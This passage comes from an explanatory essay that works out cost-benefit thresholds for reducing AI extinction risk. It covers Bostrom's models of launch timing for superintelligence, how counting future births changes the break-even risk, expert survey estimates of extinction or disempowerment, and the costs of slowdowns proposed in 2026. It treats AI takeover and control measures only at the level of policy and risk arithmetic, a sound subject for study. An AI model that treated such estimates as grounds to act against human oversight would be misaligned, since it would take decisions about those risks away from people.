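| End all deaths | 0.75 points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Prevent half of all deaths | 0.37 points | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

These cuts are slightly too large, because the delay loses those lives only if the AI would have worked. If the AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay loses 50 million lives in expectation, and the first figure falls to 0.60 points. The figures stay the same even if the cures would arrive 20 years after the AI, as long as delaying the AI by one year also delays the cures by one year.

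Jones leaves delays out of his calculations but mentions that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further. Houlden adds pauses to his model in a forum post that is also called *The AI Dilemma*. According to a correction from August 2025, the original code missed the best solutions, and pausing is optimal with some inputs.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist. He compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and that medicine developed with it could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch that kills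 everybody with probability x then increases average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so for any x below 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, so the multiplier almost cancels out. If 15 people are born over the next century for every 10 alive today, and each of those 15 lives for 73 years without superintelligence or 1,400 with it, the limit is about 96%.

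The result is very different if later generations could have the long lives anyway. Suppose that waiting 80 years would make the launch completely safe. Most people alive today would be dead by then, but most of those born in the next century would still benefit. If we assume for simplicity that every present person would miss out and every future person would live for 1,400 years, launching now is better only if the risk is below 39%. Someone who counts only the present generation would still accept a risk of up to 97%.

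Bostrom's later models allow for this kind of choice. Safety research makes the launch less risky each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. He finds that launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low, and that a delay of a few years is typically best when it is higher. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

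These delays are probably too short even for the present generation, because the models exaggerate how many people would die while waiting. Bostrom gives everybody the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch, which produces the right life expectancy of 40 years. But it also implies that about 200 million people die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Most people are young or middle-aged, and their chance of dying is low now and rises later.

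In a simplified version of the model, safety research removes a share s of the remaining risk P each year, so waiting one more year lowers the risk by s × P. The loss from waiting is the share of people who die that year, multiplied by the chance 1 − P that they would have survived the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk is larger than this loss. Counting future people divides the loss by the multiplier. The table assumes that s is about 10% and that P starts at 20%. It ignores the value of the years before the launch, which are few compared with 1,400.

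| Deaths per year while waiting | Who counts | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's rate) | Present generation | 20% | None |
| 2.5% | Multiplier of 2.5 | 9% | 8 years |
| 0.75% (actual rate) | Present generation | 7% | 11 years |
| 0.75% | Multiplier of 2.5 | 3% | 19 years |

Correcting the death rate lengthens the wait a little more than counting a century of future births does. The estimates of the longest waits are rough, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

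The length of the new lives matters much less for a delay than for a choice between now and never. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, Bostrom's limit for launching now would fall from 97% to 33%. For a one-year delay, let G be the number of years that each person would gain. The people who die during the delay lose G years each, and extinction would cost everyone else 40 + G. The cut in risk that justifies the delay is therefore

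0.75 points × G / (40 + G)

This comes to 0.25 points when people gain 20 years and 0.73 points when they gain 1,360. It cannot exceed 0.75 points, because longer lives also increase what extinction would destroy. A multiplier of 2.5 lowers the 0.25 to about 0.10 points and the 0.73 to about 0.29 points.

Bostrom considers that an old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild who has time to wait, while the grandchild might want an earlier one for the old person's sake. He expects these effects to roughly cancel. This works for families whose members are all alive. An unborn grandchild is at no risk of dying during the delay, so counting that child favours waiting, and nothing offsets this. Bostrom also points out that old, sick and poor people should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. By the same reasoning, future people should prefer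 a later launch than even the youngest child alive today.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has angered some people who work on AI risk. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom does not claim that his models settle the matter. According to a note on the forum version, he had planned a second analysis that would include future people, but set it aside because the text was already so long.

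### Disasters with survivors

An AI disaster might kill a great many people without killing everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because people live in many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. A process that destroyed global institutions would need another way to reach the survivors.

Suppose a disaster kills a tenth of humanity, or 830 million people, spread evenly across ages and countries. The number of births it prevents depends on how many children the survivors have. If they have as many each as they would have had anyway, there are 10% fewer births every year, or 1.2 billion fewer over a century. If they have more, so that annual births climb back to the projected number over 30 years, the disaster prevents only about 200 million births. If hardship keeps births 20% below the projection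 for the whole century, it prevents 2.4 billion.

The table gives the break-even probability for a $10 trillion measure that removes 10% of the risk of this disaster.

| Births after the disaster | Prevented births over 100 years | Multiplier | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | None | 1 | 12% |
| Recover over 30 years | 0.2 billion | 1.2 | 9.7% |
| Stay 10% below the projection | 1.2 billion | 2.4 | 4.9% |
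| Stay 20% below the projection | 2.4 billion | 3.9 | 3.1% |

In the third row, deaths and prevented births are both exactly a tenth of what they would be in an extinction, so the multiplier is the same as for extinction. The multiplier also depends on the ages of the dead. A disease that killed only people past childbearing age would prevent almost no births, so the multiplier would stay at 1.

Giving births and deaths equal weight causes a problem if the population recovers strongly. If the survivors had so many children that total births over the century were 830 million above the projection, the extra births would cancel the deaths and the disaster would count as no loss, which hardly anyone would accept. An analyst can avoid this by not letting extra births offset deaths, but then has to explain why a prevented birth counts as a loss if an additional one doesn't count as a gain.

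At the end of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones notes that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. His model treats the two as equivalent, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Under this section's arithmetic, which also counts prevented births, the expected loss from the extinction risk over a 100-year horizon is 830 million deaths and 1.2 billion prevented births, or about 2 billion altogether. With the certain deaths, the loss is about 1 billion if births recover over 30 years, so the extinction risk is twice as bad. If births stay 10% below the projection permanently, the two are equally bad over any horizon, and anyone who still thinks the extinction risk is worse needs a reason that doesn't depend on the number of births.

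### How the thresholds compare with expert estimates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. In the pooled answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%.

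The median is about eight times the baseline threshold for the present generation and 33 times the threshold with a multiplier of 4. The mean is higher. It is the better figure for someone who thinks all respondents are equally likely to be right, because an expected loss depends on the average probability. On either figure, the baseline measure is worth buying at any horizon.

But the question also covers permanent disempowerment, which might mean that humans lose control of their future while billions go on living and having children. A researcher who answered 10% might think most of that probability is disempowerment. If at least 12% of that 10% is extinction, the extinction risk is above the baseline threshold for the present generation. If the share is between 3% and 12%, the decision depends on the horizon. Below 3%, even a multiplier of 4 isn't enough to justify action.

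The main question also has no deadline. A measure that protects people for only the next ten years can reduce only the risk that falls in those years. If that is a tenth of the median estimate, it is 1%. That is too low to justify the baseline measure for the present generation, but high enough with a 50-year horizon. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents. One version of the question in that round had a 100-year limit, and the typical answer was still 5%.

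The wording of the question also changes the answers. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quotes the 2023 finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%, depending on how the researchers asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to critics that misconceptions about the survey have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are.

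The sample is large but selective. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and about 10% responded. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. It is also unclear whether researchers who worry about extinction were more likely to reply. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats did not stand out when a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Portfolio puts the share who named existential risk as their main concern at 3%. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a person can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about disinformation.

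Individual answers differ far more than any two horizons do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the answers of 1,321 researchers ranged from 0% to 100%. Well-known researchers disagree almost as widely. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, but stresses that their answers probably echo published surveys, so they are not independent evidence.

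| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 1% | "Doom" from AI, stated in 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI killing everyone within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction, no period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

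LeCun's estimate appears in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Hinton's in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), and Hubinger's in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the last two estimates, and attributes Williams's to a news report. Hinton added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

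Only LeCun's estimate could fall in the range where the horizon determines whether the baseline measure is worth buying. For someone whose estimate is the median, 10%, the horizon matters for much more expensive measures. If a measure removes a tenth of the risk, this person should be willing to pay up to $83 trillion counting only the present generation, and up to $332 trillion with a multiplier of 4.

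### The slowdowns that people proposed in 2026

A slowdown of AI could cost that much. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but doesn't specify how long a slowdown should last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites two more proposals from that summer, one from the AI Futures Project for US regulation and one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In Congress, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until laws protect the public from AI's dangers.

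Financial markets give a rough sign of the cost of slowing AI development. After Democrats won the US midterm elections in November, investors feared a slowdown and the S&P 500 fell by 4.4% in a day, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026). But share prices reflect expected profits, which leave out most of what AI might do for patients and consumers, and some of the fall may have had other causes.

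A rough calculation can include these wider losses. Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year, and AI would raise its growth from 2% to Jones's 10%. A one-year delay costs $9.6 trillion in the first year, close to the baseline's $10 trillion. Because the economy stays a year behind afterwards, the loss adds up to about $153 trillion over ten years. If AI would also end all deaths, the delay means 62 million more deaths, which adds $62 trillion at the baseline's $1 million per life. The table gives the break-even probability if the delay removes a tenth of the risk.

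| Losses counted | Cost | Present generation only | Multiplier of 2.5 | Multiplier of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year of lost output | $9.6 trillion | 1.2% | 0.46% | 0.29% |
| Deaths | $62 trillion | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Deaths and ten years of lost output | $215 trillion | 26% | 10% | 6.5% |

In the last row, whether to accept the delay depends on the horizon for many of the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed. Someone with the mean estimate of 18.3% should reject the delay if only the present generation counts, but accept it with a multiplier of 2.5. Someone with the median estimate of 10% would need a multiplier slightly above 2.5 to accept it. Extending the calculation beyond ten years would increase the cost, but more of it would fall on future generations, so the multiplier would begin to cancel out, as it does in a gamble. Those generations would also be so rich that being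 a year behind would hardly affect them.

The assumption that a delay removes a tenth of the risk is the weakest part of the calculation. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after companies have built a dangerous system and before they release it, because researchers can then study the system itself. A pause at that point might remove much more than a tenth, and one that comes years too early might remove much less. He also lists ways a pause could increase the danger, such as pushing development into secret military projects or letting computing power accumulate so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. If a pause raises the risk overall, e is negative and no multiplier can justify it. A longer horizon would make the pause look worse, since the added risk would threaten more people.

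The data-centre bill illustrates the problem of timing. NDTV quotes a banker who expects the data centres already under construction to keep AI development on track until 2028, so a halt to new ones would do little about a danger that arrives before then.

The tools that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for should cost much less than a slowdown, because governments could build them now and decide later whether to use them. Suppose they cost $10 billion and remove only 0.1% of the risk. The break-even probability is then 0.12% for the present generation and 0.03% with a multiplier of 4. Even if extinction makes up only a fiftieth of the median researcher's 10%, its probability is 0.2%, which is high enough to make the tools worth their price to people alive today.
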